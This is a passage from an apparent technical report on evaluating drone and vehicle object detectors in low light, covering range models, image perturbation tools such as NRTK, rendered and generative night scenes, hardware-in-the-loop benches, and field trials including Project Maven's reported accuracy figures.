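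Johnson's method uses only the finest visible bars. Two cameras with the same limit get the same predicted range, even if one of them reproduces coarser detail with much stronger contrast. In 2004 Richard Vollmerhausen and Eddie Jacobs, working on the Army's night-vision models, replaced the single limit with the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, which adds up the useful contrast at every bar width:

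TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(f)) df

C is the target's contrast with its background, and f is the fineness of the bars, in pairs per milliradian. CTF(f) is the lowest contrast at which an observer using the camera can still make out bars of that fineness, and the sum covers only the range of f in which C is higher than CTF(f). Darkness enters through the CTF, because noise raises the contrast that an observer needs. Multiplying the TTP by the target's apparent size (the square root of its area, divided by its distance) gives a value V, and the chance of success is

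P = (V/V₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (V/V₅₀)ᴱ), with E = 1.51 + 0.24 V/V₅₀

V₅₀ is the value of V at which half the attempts succeed. It depends on the task and on how similar the possible targets are. In clear air, V is inversely proportional to distance, so halving the distance raises a 50% chance of success to about 80%, and doubling it lowers the chance to about 24%.

The Army's Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM) implements this metric in software. The user links components for the target, air, lens, chip, display and eye, and the program plots the probability of success against distance. The program generates no images, so a designer can compare a great many lenses and chips with little computation.

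The model's last two components, the display and the human eye, do not apply to a neural detector, and V₅₀ comes from experiments with people. Engineers can adapt the model by removing those components, running the detector on images with known blur and noise, and fitting a new V₅₀ to its detection rate. The new constant would apply only to that detector and that set of targets. The detectors in *AegisBench* differed so much under the same mild darkening that no single constant could describe them all. Contrast may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Any model in Johnson's tradition predicts that reflective strips make a pedestrian in black easier to detect at night, yet two of the three cars that Kidd and Spivey tested did not slow for the strips at all. Range models are therefore useful for choosing a camera but weak at predicting what a particular detector will do with its images.

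### Altering images that already exist

A perturbation test measures the detector directly by running it on existing photographs that software has altered in known steps. Kitware developed one of the better documented tools, the open-source *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, with Pentagon funding for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that builds shared tools for evaluating military AI. NRTK's physics comes from pyBSM, a package that models how light travels through the air and how a sensor turns it into an image. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* divides the alterations into those that occur before light reaches the sensor, those inside the sensor, and those that occur afterwards, such as compression.

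NRTK's introductory notebook starts with a photograph of an American tank that is 3.19 metres wide and spans about 165 pixels, so each pixel covers 1.9 centimetres. The user then describes the camera to simulate: a lens opening of 27.5 centimetres, a focal length of 4 metres, pixels 8 micrometres wide, an exposure of up to 30 milliseconds, a read noise of 25 electrons, and the quantum efficiency at each wavelength. The simulated aircraft flies at 100 metres per second at an altitude of 9,000 metres. The tank is 10 kilometres away along the ground, or 13.5 kilometres in a straight line. pyBSM uses these inputs to calculate the blur, resample the picture to the new pixel size and add the sensor's noise. In the resulting image, each pixel covers 2.7 centimetres and the tank spans about 120 pixels.

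These are daylight settings, and the scenario is named "niceday" in the notebook. The f/14.5 lens puts about a hundredth as much light on each unit of sensor area as the f/1.4 lens in the earlier photon budget. A tester who wants a night result has to change the lens, the exposure and the light, not just darken the output.

#### One sweep, step by step

NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* records a complete sweep. Kitware's engineers ran a small general-purpose detector on one drone photograph of a street, and it marked 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. They scored all later results against these 23 detections, so a score of 1 means the detections are unchanged, and an object the detector missed in the original never counts against it. They estimated the scale from the people in the picture (1.7 metres over 58 pixels, or 2.9 centimetres per pixel) and assumed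 the drone was at 75 metres.

They then passed the photograph through the camera model with the estimated original settings. The score was exactly 1, which confirmed that the procedure itself did not degrade the detections. Next they varied only the number of bits the chip records per pixel, from 1 to 16, and compared the new detections with the reference. The mAP50 stayed at 1 from 16 bits down to about 10 and fell sharply below 9. Cars needed the most bits for a perfect score, and at about 3 bits the detector labelled one object a boat. The original was an ordinary JPEG with 8 bits per colour, so the threshold probably depends on how the model spread that scene over the chip's range, and it could differ for another scene.

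The notebook's "noise sweep" varies rounding and leaves random noise unchanged. Rounding does matter in the dark. With NRTK's default settings, 12 bits cover a range of 100,000 electrons, so one step is about 24 electrons. A pixel that collects 7 electrons under a bright full moon would then usually register as zero. Real cameras avoid this by raising their gain, so a tester has to enter the matching electron range.

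*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) uses the same photograph and detector for sweeps of haze and of water on the lens.

| Setting | Range | Steps | Effect on the detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per pixel | 1 to 16 | 16 | No loss above about 10 bits, sharp loss below 9 |
| Pixel width | 20 to 200 micrometres | 30 | General decline, with false buses and traffic lights at large widths |
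| Haze factor | 0 to 2.7 | 30 | Nearly straight decline, reaching zero at about 2.5 |
| Water drops on the lens | 0 to 275 | 15 | Uneven decline that depends on where the drops land |

In the haze sweep, a factor of about 1 already removed small and distant objects. For the water drops, RichardWebster and Veenhuis advise repeating the test with different random placements, since two runs with the same number of drops can give different scores. The four results demonstrate the procedure well, but they all come from one photograph and one detector, so they don't support claims about detectors in general.

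#### Choosing the settings for a night test

The quickest way to simulate darkness in NRTK is to multiply every pixel value by a constant. NRTK's *Extreme Illumination Simulation Module* gives 0.15 as an example of a very dark setting. Image files usually store brightness on a curve, so this corresponds to about 65 times less light, roughly the difference between a well-lit street and a bright full moon. The multiplication reduces the original's 256 brightness levels to 39 but adds no photon noise. Kitware recommends the tool for early screening only.

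The full sensor model can add the noise if the tester picks sensible values. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* rightly describes read noise as the main noise in low light, but its "light" example sets it to 500,000 electrons and its "heavy" one to 10 million. Both values exceed what the module's default pixel can hold, though they make the effect visible in a bright example picture. For a silicon camera under a quarter moon, a tester would keep the read noise at a couple of electrons and reduce the light until the average pixel collects a fraction of one. The same documentation recommends using ranges that match real deployments rather than arbitrary numerical sweeps.

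It also gives advice on reading the resulting curves. A steady decline is easier to tolerate than a sudden drop, where a small change in conditions causes a large loss. The ranking of two detectors can also change along the curve, so the better one depends on which conditions matter to the user. Kitware's engineers advise setting the acceptable loss before testing. They add that a 2% drop might be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for identifying a threat, and that the results "inform but do not replace operational validation".

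Software has its clearest advantage in testing combinations of settings. According to checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, three settings with five values each require 125 passes through the whole set of images. The tutorial's example took about 2.2 seconds per image on a computer without a graphics processor. At that speed, 125 passes through 1,000 images would take a little over three days and could run unattended, whereas each of Kidd and Spivey's track runs needed a driver, a car and a dark road.

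There is some evidence that artificial darkening has something in common with real darkness. In *Shedding Light on Darkness*, Premakumara, Jalaian and Suri (2023) retrained four detectors on images with synthetic changes in brightness, using a general photo collection and ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs. Their findings suggest that the retraining made the detectors more robust to real changes in conditions. This supports training on altered images, but it does not establish that a detector will score the same on an altered image as on a real night.

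### Rendering a scene under a computed sky

A darkened daytime photograph keeps the sun's shadows, and its street lamps stay off. To change where the light comes from, engineers build a three-dimensional model of the scene and compute the image from it.

The engineers start with the shapes of the ground, buildings, vehicles and people, and give each surface a reflectance at every wavelength the camera can detect. Foliage needs care because it reflects far more near-infrared light than visible light and can look bright to a silicon camera without an infrared filter. The date, time and place determine the moon's phase and position. The engineers add starlight, airglow and any lamps, and choose the height, thickness and extent of the clouds. They can check the computed clouds against measurements like those of Jechow and colleagues.

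The program then traces rays of light backwards from each pixel into the scene, from surface to surface, until they reach the moon, the sky or a lamp. Adding up the light carried along these paths gives the radiance that arrives at the pixel. A sensor model converts this radiance into an average number of electrons, using the same calculation as the photon budget, and draws a random count for each pixel around that average. Under a quarter moon, the average is 0.3 electrons, so 74% of pixels collect none in a given frame. Finally, the model adds blur, read noise and rounding, and applies the camera's processing if the manufacturer has disclosed it.

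The simulator produces an image and the exact position, distance and identity of every object in it. As with surveyed targets in a dark hall, the labels need no human annotators. Engineers can also keep the scene fixed and change only the moonlight. If the detector misses a pedestrian when the light is dimmed, they can raise the light in steps until it finds the pedestrian again.

A rendering program can follow only a limited number of random light paths, so its pictures contain graininess that, in low-light scenes, is easily confused with photon noise. Halving this graininess takes four times as many paths. If engineers leave too much of it in, the detector is tested on noise that no real camera would record, and if they remove it with smoothing software, fine detail may disappear. Many driving simulators avoid this computation by using the fast graphics of video games. They produce ordinary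 8-bit colour pictures, often without modelling a particular camera, and do little to simulate the lens or chip. A scene that looks convincingly dark in such a simulator may not correspond to any definite light level in lux.

For thermal cameras, the renderer has to calculate temperatures instead of moonlight. It works out how much heat each surface absorbed during the day and how fast it has cooled since, so a scene set at midnight depends on the previous afternoon's weather. It also adds heat sources such as engines and people.

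Space engineers have the strongest reasons to rely on rendered scenes, because they cannot take a camera to an asteroid to test it. Panicucci, Ornati and Topputo (2024), in *RETINA*, describe how developers of camera-based navigation start with purpose-built renderers such as the European Space Agency's PANGU and Airbus's SurRender, then run the software on representative flight processors to check its speed, and only afterwards add a camera to the test. Drone developers could follow the same order, since a detector that takes half a second per frame on the aircraft's own processor may be useless even if its detections are correct.

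### Turning day into night with a generative model

Building a three-dimensional model of every street is slow. Generative models avoid this step by learning from photographs what night looks like and converting labelled daytime images into night versions. Each night version should show the same objects in the same places, so that the labels still apply. These models can make headlamps and windows appear lit and add reflections on a wet road, which multiplying the brightness of an image cannot do.

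CycleGAN, an established design, can learn to convert between day and night pictures without paired photographs of the same scene. Developers train one network to turn day pictures into night ones and another to do the reverse. They train two more to distinguish the results from real photographs, which pushes the converters towards realistic output. The training also penalises any difference between an original day picture and the version converted to night and back. This makes the converters less likely to move or delete objects, but does not rule it out. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) includes CycleGAN among the alterations in its framework for testing driver-assistance software.

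More recent tools use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. NRTK's *Apply Generative Perturbations* shows how a tester can steer such a model with a written instruction, such as "change the time to night". The *DiffusionPerturber* takes 50 steps by default and has two main controls. Raising one makes the picture follow the instruction more closely, and raising the other keeps it closer to the original. The tester should fix the random seed, because the same instruction can otherwise produce a different image each time.

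Neither kind of model has a setting for lux, read noise or exposure time. A tester can ask for a moonless night but not for 0.002 lux, and so cannot plot recall against illuminance. Errors in the images can also make the score wrong. If the model paints over a pedestrian on a dark verge, the original label remains, and the detector loses points for missing someone who is no longer in the image. Somebody therefore has to check at least a sample of the images by eye. NRTK's *How-To Guides* label the generative tools experimental, and their best use at present is probably to search for failures that engineers can then reproduce with a calibrated method.

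### Showing computed scenes to a real camera

A hardware-in-the-loop test combines computed scenes with real equipment. In the optical version, a screen shows the scene to the actual camera through a set of lenses. Engineers still control the simulated moon and clouds, and the images reflect the camera's own noise, exposure control and image processing, as they would in a dark hall.

RETINA, a bench at the Politecnico di Milano for testing spacecraft cameras, fits on a board measuring 60 by 120 centimetres inside a black box. Its screen is a miniature OLED display, 18.7 by 11.75 millimetres, with 1,920 by 1,200 pixels. An OLED pixel emits no light when it is off, so space appears black, whereas the backlight of an ordinary liquid-crystal screen would leak through. One group of lenses resizes the screen's image, and another makes the rays parallel, as if they came from a very distant object.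 The bench can therefore show targets farther away than a dark hall would allow.

The adjustable lenses let one bench serve many cameras. For the picture to fill the camera's view, its height must equal 2f × tan(view/2), where f is the focal length of the lens that makes the rays parallel. With the bare screen, that focal length would have to be 30 millimetres for a camera with a 22-degree view and 168 millimetres for one with a 4-degree view. RETINA's designers cover that range by changing the size of the intermediate image, so they don't need a new lens for each camera. They then measure the remaining distortion and misalignment and correct the picture to within tens of arcseconds.

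Brightness is harder to get right than geometry. Panicucci and colleagues mention an earlier bench at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory whose brightness calibration gave unsatisfactory results because the screen's light did not rise in proportion to the pixel values. For RETINA, they leave this calibration to separate, preliminary work. In a test of night vision on the ground, a wrong brightness scale would mean the wrong number of photons, which is the quantity under test. A display that mixes red, green and blue also cannot reproduce the near-infrared part of moonlight or airglow. Engineers must leave simulated sensor noise out of the displayed image, since the real camera adds its own and the noise would otherwise count twice.

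Benches with robotic arms move a real camera around a physical model under a lamp, so they don't need a screen. Panicucci and colleagues describe them as more realistic but more expensive, with a limited range of movement. They say teams usually start on an optical bench and then move to a robotic one.

Defence laboratories use related equipment. CSIR's *Optronics motion simulation facility* describes a laboratory at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research that connects real electro-optical sensors to simulated scenarios for research on day and night surveillance. CSIR says the laboratory offers repeatable tests at lower cost and risk than flight trials. The listed uses include target tracking, missile seekers and missile-warning systems for aircraft, but CSIR publishes no low-light detection rates alongside them. RETINA and the CSIR laboratory show that the technique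 works for demanding sensors, but not whether it predicts a neural detector's performance under a quarter moon.

### When each output changes the next image

Most of the tests so far use fixed images. The detector processes a stored picture, the tester scores the boxes, and the next picture is the same whether the detector was right or wrong. In a closed-loop test, the detector's output controls a simulated vehicle, and the vehicle's movement determines the next picture. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, the vehicle brakes late and gets closer to the pedestrian, which changes the size, lighting and blur of everything in view.

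The difference can be large even with a simple rule. Suppose that, to avoid braking for false alarms, a car brakes only after its detector has found a pedestrian in three consecutive frames, and its camera records 30 frames a second. If the detector finds the pedestrian in half the frames, at random, the car takes 14 frames on average to start braking, or about half a second. At 40 km/h it covers 5 metres in that time. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only one frame out of five, the average rises to 155 frames, and the car covers 57 metres. A 60% drop in recall has increased the distance elevenfold. In reality the misses would cluster, because a detector that misses a dark coat in one frame will probably miss it in the next, while detection would improve as the pedestrian came into the headlamps. A closed-loop simulation can include both effects, which a recall figure from stored images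 leaves out.

PerturbationDrive, which Leonhard and colleagues published in March 2026, supports both kinds of test. In closed-loop mode, it intercepts each frame on its way from a driving simulator to the software under test, alters it and passes it on, fast enough for 30 frames a second. It offers 38 single-frame alterations, including noise, blur and brightness changes, as well as moving effects such as rain, smoke and glare. It can also alter only the parts of the picture that the driving network relies on most. Each alteration has five strengths. In the simplest procedure, the program raises the strength until the car crashes, leaves its lane or completes the run at the highest strength.

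Trying every alteration on every road would take too long, so the framework can also search for failures. The researchers first ran 2,450 simulated drives, combining 49 alterations, five strengths and ten roads, and ranked the alterations by how badly they disrupted a lane-keeping network called DAVE-2. An evolutionary algorithm then uses this ranking. It tries a group of combinations of road shape, alteration and strength, keeps those that push the car furthest from the centre of its lane, varies them and tries again. With the default settings, a search can run up to 7,500 drives of 30 seconds each, or more than 62 hours of driving. Searching for crashes on that scale on a real track would be slow and dangerous.

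The strengths have no physical units, so a failure at strength four does not correspond to a particular level of moonlight. Leonhard and colleagues set the top of each scale just below the point at which three people agreed that they could no longer tell from the picture how to drive. This is a sensible limit for a general robustness test, but it excludes scenes that are too dark for a person but still usable by a good sensor. The ranking also comes from DAVE-2, a 2016 design that steers directly from camera images. A system that detects pedestrians and brakes for them could have quite different weaknesses.

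### Synthetic images in the drone industry

Most public information about the use of computed images for drones in 2026 comes from AI suppliers and military customers, so it is better evidence of demand than of what drone makers do in their own laboratories. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports on a partnership between AI Verse, a French producer of synthetic data, and Scaleout, a Swedish AI company. They plan to use synthetic images to train software for surveillance and hostile-drone detection, then improve it by federated learning, in which each site trains on its own footage and shares only the changes to the model. Their reasoning applies well to night operations, because a detector needs thousands of examples in different light and weather, and footage from active operations is often too sensitive or too large to send elsewhere.

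Military users also want to produce such images themselves. DefenseScoop reports in its *synthetic data* coverage that US Special Operations Command wants a "self-service" platform to generate them and improve its drones' computer vision. With one, a unit could, in principle, prepare its drones for a particular valley in next week's moonlight without waiting for a contractor.

These projects mainly concern training, which complicates using the same tools for testing. A detector trained on one renderer's moonlit scenes may learn that renderer's quirks, such as overly clean shadows or a repeated noise pattern, and then score well on any test that contains them. Developers can reduce this problem by testing with a different renderer and sensor model than they used for training, and by keeping a set of real night images that the detector has never processed.

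## The case for trusting only trials outdoors at night

Checking synthetic night images against real ones means taking a camera outdoors after dark. Some evaluators would make the main test a field trial, held outdoors with real targets under whatever light and weather occur. In the strict version of this view, only field trials should count towards a decision to deploy.

Organisations seldom say publicly that they trust only outdoor trials at night. Kitware treats simulation as early screening, not as a replacement for operational validation. The US Army's night-vision centre offers manufacturers field experiments and a night-vision firing range alongside virtual prototyping, according to the Army's *Army C5ISR Center, industry collaborate to advance night-vision technology* (2026). The case for trusting only outdoor night trials rests on conditions that designers overlook and on how users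 behave.

### Conditions nobody thought to simulate

A simulation contains only what its designers put in. Much of the public evidence that this matters comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Engineers normally include the turret when they build a digital tank, so a simulated test could miss that last problem.

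A different camera angle can cause similar failures. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes General Daniel Simpson on a missile detector whose first images came from a sensor viewing a single missile from an oblique angle. On images from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above, the detector was right about 25% of the time. Neither case involved darkness, but night could bring its own unexpected problems, such as dew on the lens or insects gathering in front of an infrared lamp.

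These examples are weaker evidence for field trials than they seem. Engineers can simulate jungle, a missing turret or a steep camera angle once they know it matters. A field trial in Afghanistan would have shown a 70% success rate and missed the problem in the Philippines, because it would have included no jungle. An outdoor trial includes every condition of one place on one date, but a system later used elsewhere can still meet new ones. Relying only on outdoor trials would therefore require testing in several places and seasons, at several times the cost.

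### The people who use the system

A field trial can also show what people do with a detector's output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that American special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. More than half of its detections were wrong. Yet during one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A test on stored images could have measured the wrong detections but not predicted that the troops would disconnect the software.

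Users can also trust a detector too much. Kraus cites an officer who described approving Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If operators work like that, the system with human review is hardly more accurate than the detector alone.

A 2019 night attack in Syria shows how much can depend on the steps after detection. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost his right arm, says that two friends were driving him home from work. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was a success by the usual measures, since there was a vehicle where the software marked one, but the dispute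 is about who was inside. An operational test can include that problem by mixing civilian vehicles with military ones and recording how often the crew decides correctly.

Watching a system work outdoors also persuades people, which is not always an advantage. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) describes how Joey Temple, a veteran targeting officer, at first refused even a demonstration of Maven. He changed his mind during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when he saw people and threats around the airport mapped on its display in real time. Temple still calls himself a sceptic and wants to know how reliable the system is, but one impressive night doesn't provide an error rate.

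### Recent trials and what they disclosed

The UK's third WINTERMUTE trial, in March 2025, was the country's largest test of military AI across land, sea and air. About 200 scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked with military personnel, companies and foreign partners at Portland Harbour, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. Over five days, they recorded visible, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft, mainly to develop automatic target recognition. *At the heart of the UK's largest multi-domain AI defence trial* (2025), from Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that coordinated the trial, describes warships, tanks and a Chinook helicopter moving in synchronised formations. Neither account mentions any runs at night or gives a light level, cloud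 cover or error rate.

Some companies used the trial to test their own products. Chess Dynamics ran its tracking software on daylight and infrared cameras in "varied visibility conditions", according to Shephard's *Chess Dynamics successfully demonstrates Vision4ce AI-driven tracker*. That phrase could cover anything from haze to dusk. In its own statement, in sUAS News' *Chess Dynamics’ VISION4CE tracking technology demonstrates outstanding performance at DSTL trials* (2025), the company calls the results proof of a market-leading position. It also says the trial exposed specific failure cases and produced feedback from military users. It does not list those failures, though a list would be far more useful to a buyer than the praise.

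In Project VANAHEIM, Dstl and the British Army give counter-drone equipment to light infantry units to find out what works in realistic conditions. They tested systems from 13 suppliers in Germany and Poland in summer 2025 and planned more tests in Lithuania for summer 2026, according to the UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. The published account does not include which systems worked, in what light or cloud, or with what error rates.

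The same account covers ANVIL, software that helps drones find and identify targets. Soldiers can use it to adapt a detector to new targets or changing conditions within 24 hours, and Dstl is issuing it to three Army units. The account again gives no light levels, cloud conditions or error rates, before or after retraining. Fast retraining makes field trials more useful, since a team that finds a failure one night could try a fix the next. But the first night's score no longer applies to the retrained detector, which may have become worse at something it did well before.

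Deepnight's trials are the most directly relevant to darkness. The Californian company makes software that is supposed to improve night-vision images, and the US Army and Air Force have been testing it since 2025. The most recent trials took place in April 2026 at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana and the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI algorithm to support missions in low-light scenarios* (2026). The article's named source is Deepnight's chief executive. The version non-subscribers can read doesn't give the light level in lux, the cloud cover or an error rate.

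The Defense Post's *California Tech Duo Uses AI to Transform Night Protection at Military Bases* credits the software with raising a camera's sensitivity about tenfold, but this is best treated as a company claim until someone publishes a measurement. Software can combine information from neighbouring pixels and successive frames, or fill in detail from patterns it learned in training, but it can't make a pixel collect more photons. If the figure held for the silicon camera in the earlier photon budget, a scene under a quarter moon (0.01 lux) would look like one under an ordinary full moon (0.1 lux). Testers could check this by running a detector on the same footage with and without the software, and comparing recall and false alarms. A clearer picture would not be enough to confirm the claim, because the added detail might be wrong.

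### Maven's accuracy figures

Maven is unusual in having public accuracy figures from outside the laboratory. Defense One (2017) reported on Maven's first trial in the Middle East, where the software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone. Bloomberg published the best-known comparison in February 2024.

| Period | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, first days of the trial | About 60% of objects identified correctly | Defense One |
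| Just over a week into the trial, after software updates | About 80% | Defense One |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Reported in 2024 | Tanks: soldiers about 84%, Maven about 60% | Bloomberg |
| Reported in 2024, harder conditions | Maven as low as 30% | Bloomberg |

People often misquote the 30% figure, as York (2024) does in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article that attributes it to snow alone. Bloomberg gives three possible causes: snow, cloud cover, or a search for a new type of object. Cloud hides the ground from a satellite, but above a low-flying drone it changes how much light reaches the ground, so the 30% is not evidence about dark nights. These reports also omit the number of images and the false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether Maven, at 60%, was missing tanks, reporting tanks that weren't there, or both.

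The rise from 60% to 80% in 2017 is good evidence that engineers learn quickly from a field trial, but weaker evidence of how good the software was, because they changed it during the test and measured it again in the same setting. Maven's developers had to adapt it again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. York reports that the American general Christopher Donahue told the New York Times that the war "became our laboratory". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the early models were not suited to snow or tanks, and that American teams collected new images and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

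The 2024 figures are now old, and later public claims mostly concern speed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran much of Maven, saying that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says that the wider Maven platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but supports this with figures for staffing and targets struck, not detection accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions improving the models to "meet or exceed human detection" but gives no numbers.

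Detectors on the drones themselves seem to have had more trouble. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American autonomous drones she investigated, although the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She wants the Pentagon to publish concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable. For night performance, that would mean reporting the light level with each result.

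### How many nights qualify

A trial team can book a week with the right moon years ahead, but it can't predict whether the sky will be clear until a few days before. Suppose a team near Berlin wants to test a drone around the March equinox. It needs a clear sky and a moon that is 40 to 60% lit and stays at least 30 degrees above the horizon for two hours of full darkness.

The lit fraction of the moon is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the moon and the sun as seen from the Earth. It is between 40% and 60% when θ is between 78 and 102 degrees. Since θ grows by 12.2 degrees a day, the moon takes 1.9 days to cross that range while waxing and another 1.9 while waning. In March, the waning half-moon stays below 20 degrees at Berlin's latitude, so only the waxing half-moon is high enough. The last row of the table assumes that 30% of nights are clear.

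| Requirement | Nights left per lunar month |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 |
| Moon 40 to 60% lit | 3.8 |
| Moon also high enough in full darkness | 1.9 |
| Sky also clear | 0.6 |

If two candidate nights each had an independent 30% chance of being clear, the team would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of at least one clear night. Weather tends to persist from one night to the next, which lowers that chance. Accepting a wider range of moon phases would add nights, but the moonlight would then vary several-fold between those nights.

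The light changes even on a good night. After full darkness begins, the moon sinks from about 54 degrees to 30 in just under three hours. This reduces the light on level ground by 38%, not counting the extra loss from moonlight passing through more air. A team comparing two cameras therefore has to fly them together or alternate between them.

Software updates also come more often than suitable test nights. Bloomberg reports that the Maven platform went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, or about one every six days. At 0.6 suitable nights a month, most versions would go into service without being tested under a clear half-moon. A strict rule that only field trials count would either keep those versions out of service or stop the updates.

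### Cost, safety and ground truth

Outdoor night trials are expensive to repeat if the sky conditions are wrong. Frazer-Nash says that organising and running the week at Portland took almost five months and involved more than 15 suppliers. Savage reports in *UK holds beach landing exercise to train and develop AI technologies* that an earlier British exercise on a Hampshire beach occupied 130 people, 13 vessels and more than 50 cameras and sensors for five days. If cloud had covered the one useful night, the organisers would have had to accept the wrong conditions or pay for another trial. A trial with one drone and two trucks costs far less, but it includes fewer of the surprises that justify going outdoors.

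Testing whole vehicles can be dangerous as well. Manson told Bateman about a boat that accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it. The autonomous boat threw the other boat's captain into the water, then turned towards the captain, and the team stopped the test to write new safety procedures. Darkness would make it harder to rescue someone from the water. Safety rules can also remove conditions that a trial should include. For example, if range staff keep all bystanders away, the trial cannot measure how often the detector mistakes a bystander for a soldier.

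Scoring a detector outdoors requires ground truth, an independent record of what was in view. Organisers can create it by placing the targets, as they can in a dark hall. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial in which Dstl and an Army bomb-disposal regiment spread dozens of replica mines over varied terrain for several weeks. In an earlier trial on Salisbury Plain, Dstl staff placed tanks and other armoured vehicles among harmless vehicles and buildings, with camouflage and obscurants such as smoke, according to the UK government's *Dstl hosts pioneering trial to aid AI target recognition*.

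Moving targets are harder, because the team has to know where each one was in every frame. People can carry satellite receivers, but a position error of 3 metres at a distance of 500 metres shifts the expected box by about 17 pixels in the 2,000-pixel camera used in earlier examples. A person half a metre wide covers only about 3 pixels, so in a group the team may not be able to tell from the receiver data which person the detector found. A thermal camera mounted beside the camera under test can help annotators find people when the test camera's picture is black. Animals and passers-by carry no receivers, so a correct detection of one may be scored as a false alarm.

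Recording the raw sensor data solves part of the repetition problem. A team can run every later version of the detector on data from the same night, and the large datasets from WINTERMUTE and Salisbury Plain could be used this way. But the team cannot change the camera, the exposure or the flight path in a recording, and the recording is no longer an independent test once developers have trained on it.

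### Simulation first, then the field

A small American study combined simulated and outdoor tests. In *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*, Clark (2021), a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, evaluated SPOTR for special operations teams. The software detects people, weapons and vehicles from a small drone. Clark first checked that the simulation software was suitable, then used simulated flights to learn how SPOTR behaved. Next, he ran hardware-in-the-loop tests in several zones of a simulated landscape, and finally he tested SPOTR outdoors in three zones.

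Clark judged SPOTR by its accuracy, the number of objects it detected and its detection range. He compared its accuracy with the requirements in both the simulated and outdoor phases, so readers can check whether it dropped between them. The drone company AeroVironment gave technical and experimental support, so the study was not fully independent of industry. The study was also exploratory and aimed to recommend improvements and prepare for work by later student teams.

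The same order would suit a night test. A team could simulate hundreds of combinations of moon, cloud and distance, find where recall starts to fall, and save its few suitable nights for those conditions. It would still need some flights in conditions where the simulation predicts no trouble, because testing only the predicted weak points would not reveal the ones the simulation missed.

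## Does the sensor record the same image under simulated night?

The number of outdoor flights a team needs depends partly on how closely its simulated images match real ones. The brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise that the camera records can match, but individual pixels cannot, because photons arrive at random and even two real frames of the same scene differ. A test in a dark hall uses a real sensor under artificial light, so its errors come from the light and the surroundings. A software simulation also has to model the sensor, which adds more errors.

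### Errors in a dark hall

The lamps' spectrum is one source of error. Suppose lamp A emits only green light, at 555 nanometres, and lamp B emits the same green light plus an equal power of near-infrared light at 850 nanometres. Both lamps produce the same lux reading. A watt of light at 850 nanometres contains 1.53 times as many photons as a watt at 555. If the chip converts 70% of the green photons into electrons but only 30% of the near-infrared ones, lamp B's near-infrared light adds 1.53 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 66%, to the signal from a grey target. The table uses the pixel from the earlier photon budget, without an infrared-blocking filter.

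| | Lamp A | Lamp B |
|---|---|---|
| Lux meter reading | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grey target, reflects 30% of both colours | 7.4 electrons | 12.3 electrons |
| Green car, reflects 10% of both colours | 2.5 electrons | 4.1 electrons |
| Hedge, reflects 10% of green and 50% of near-infrared | 2.5 electrons | 10.6 electrons |

Under lamp A, the car and the hedge are equally bright. Under lamp B, the hedge is 2.6 times brighter and the car appears as a dark shape in front of it. The choice of lamp therefore changes the contrast as well as the amount of light, and making lamp A brighter would not correct the contrast.

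Real lamps can differ more than these two. White LEDs emit almost no near-infrared light, while a filament at 2,856 kelvin, a common standard for testing night-vision tubes, emits nearly four times as many photons between 700 and 1,000 nanometres as in the visible range. On a moonless night, much of the light that a silicon camera can detect is near-infrared. If a test hall uses white LEDs to match such a night in lux, a camera without an infrared filter receives less light than it would outdoors and seems worse than it is. If the hall uses a filament lamp to match moonlight in lux, the camera seems better than it is, because moonlight contains less near-infrared light than the lamp for the same number of lux.

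Filters can introduce the same error. The "neutral" grey filters used to dim test lamps are not neutral across the visible and near-infrared range (Scopatz, Mazzetta and Ennerson, 2010, *Motivation and approach to creating true color temperature low light level V-NIR*). If a filter lets through 1% of visible light and 2% of near-infrared, two of them together let through 0.01% and 0.04%, making the near-infrared four times too strong relative to the visible light. The error grows with each added filter, so it is worst in the darkest tests.

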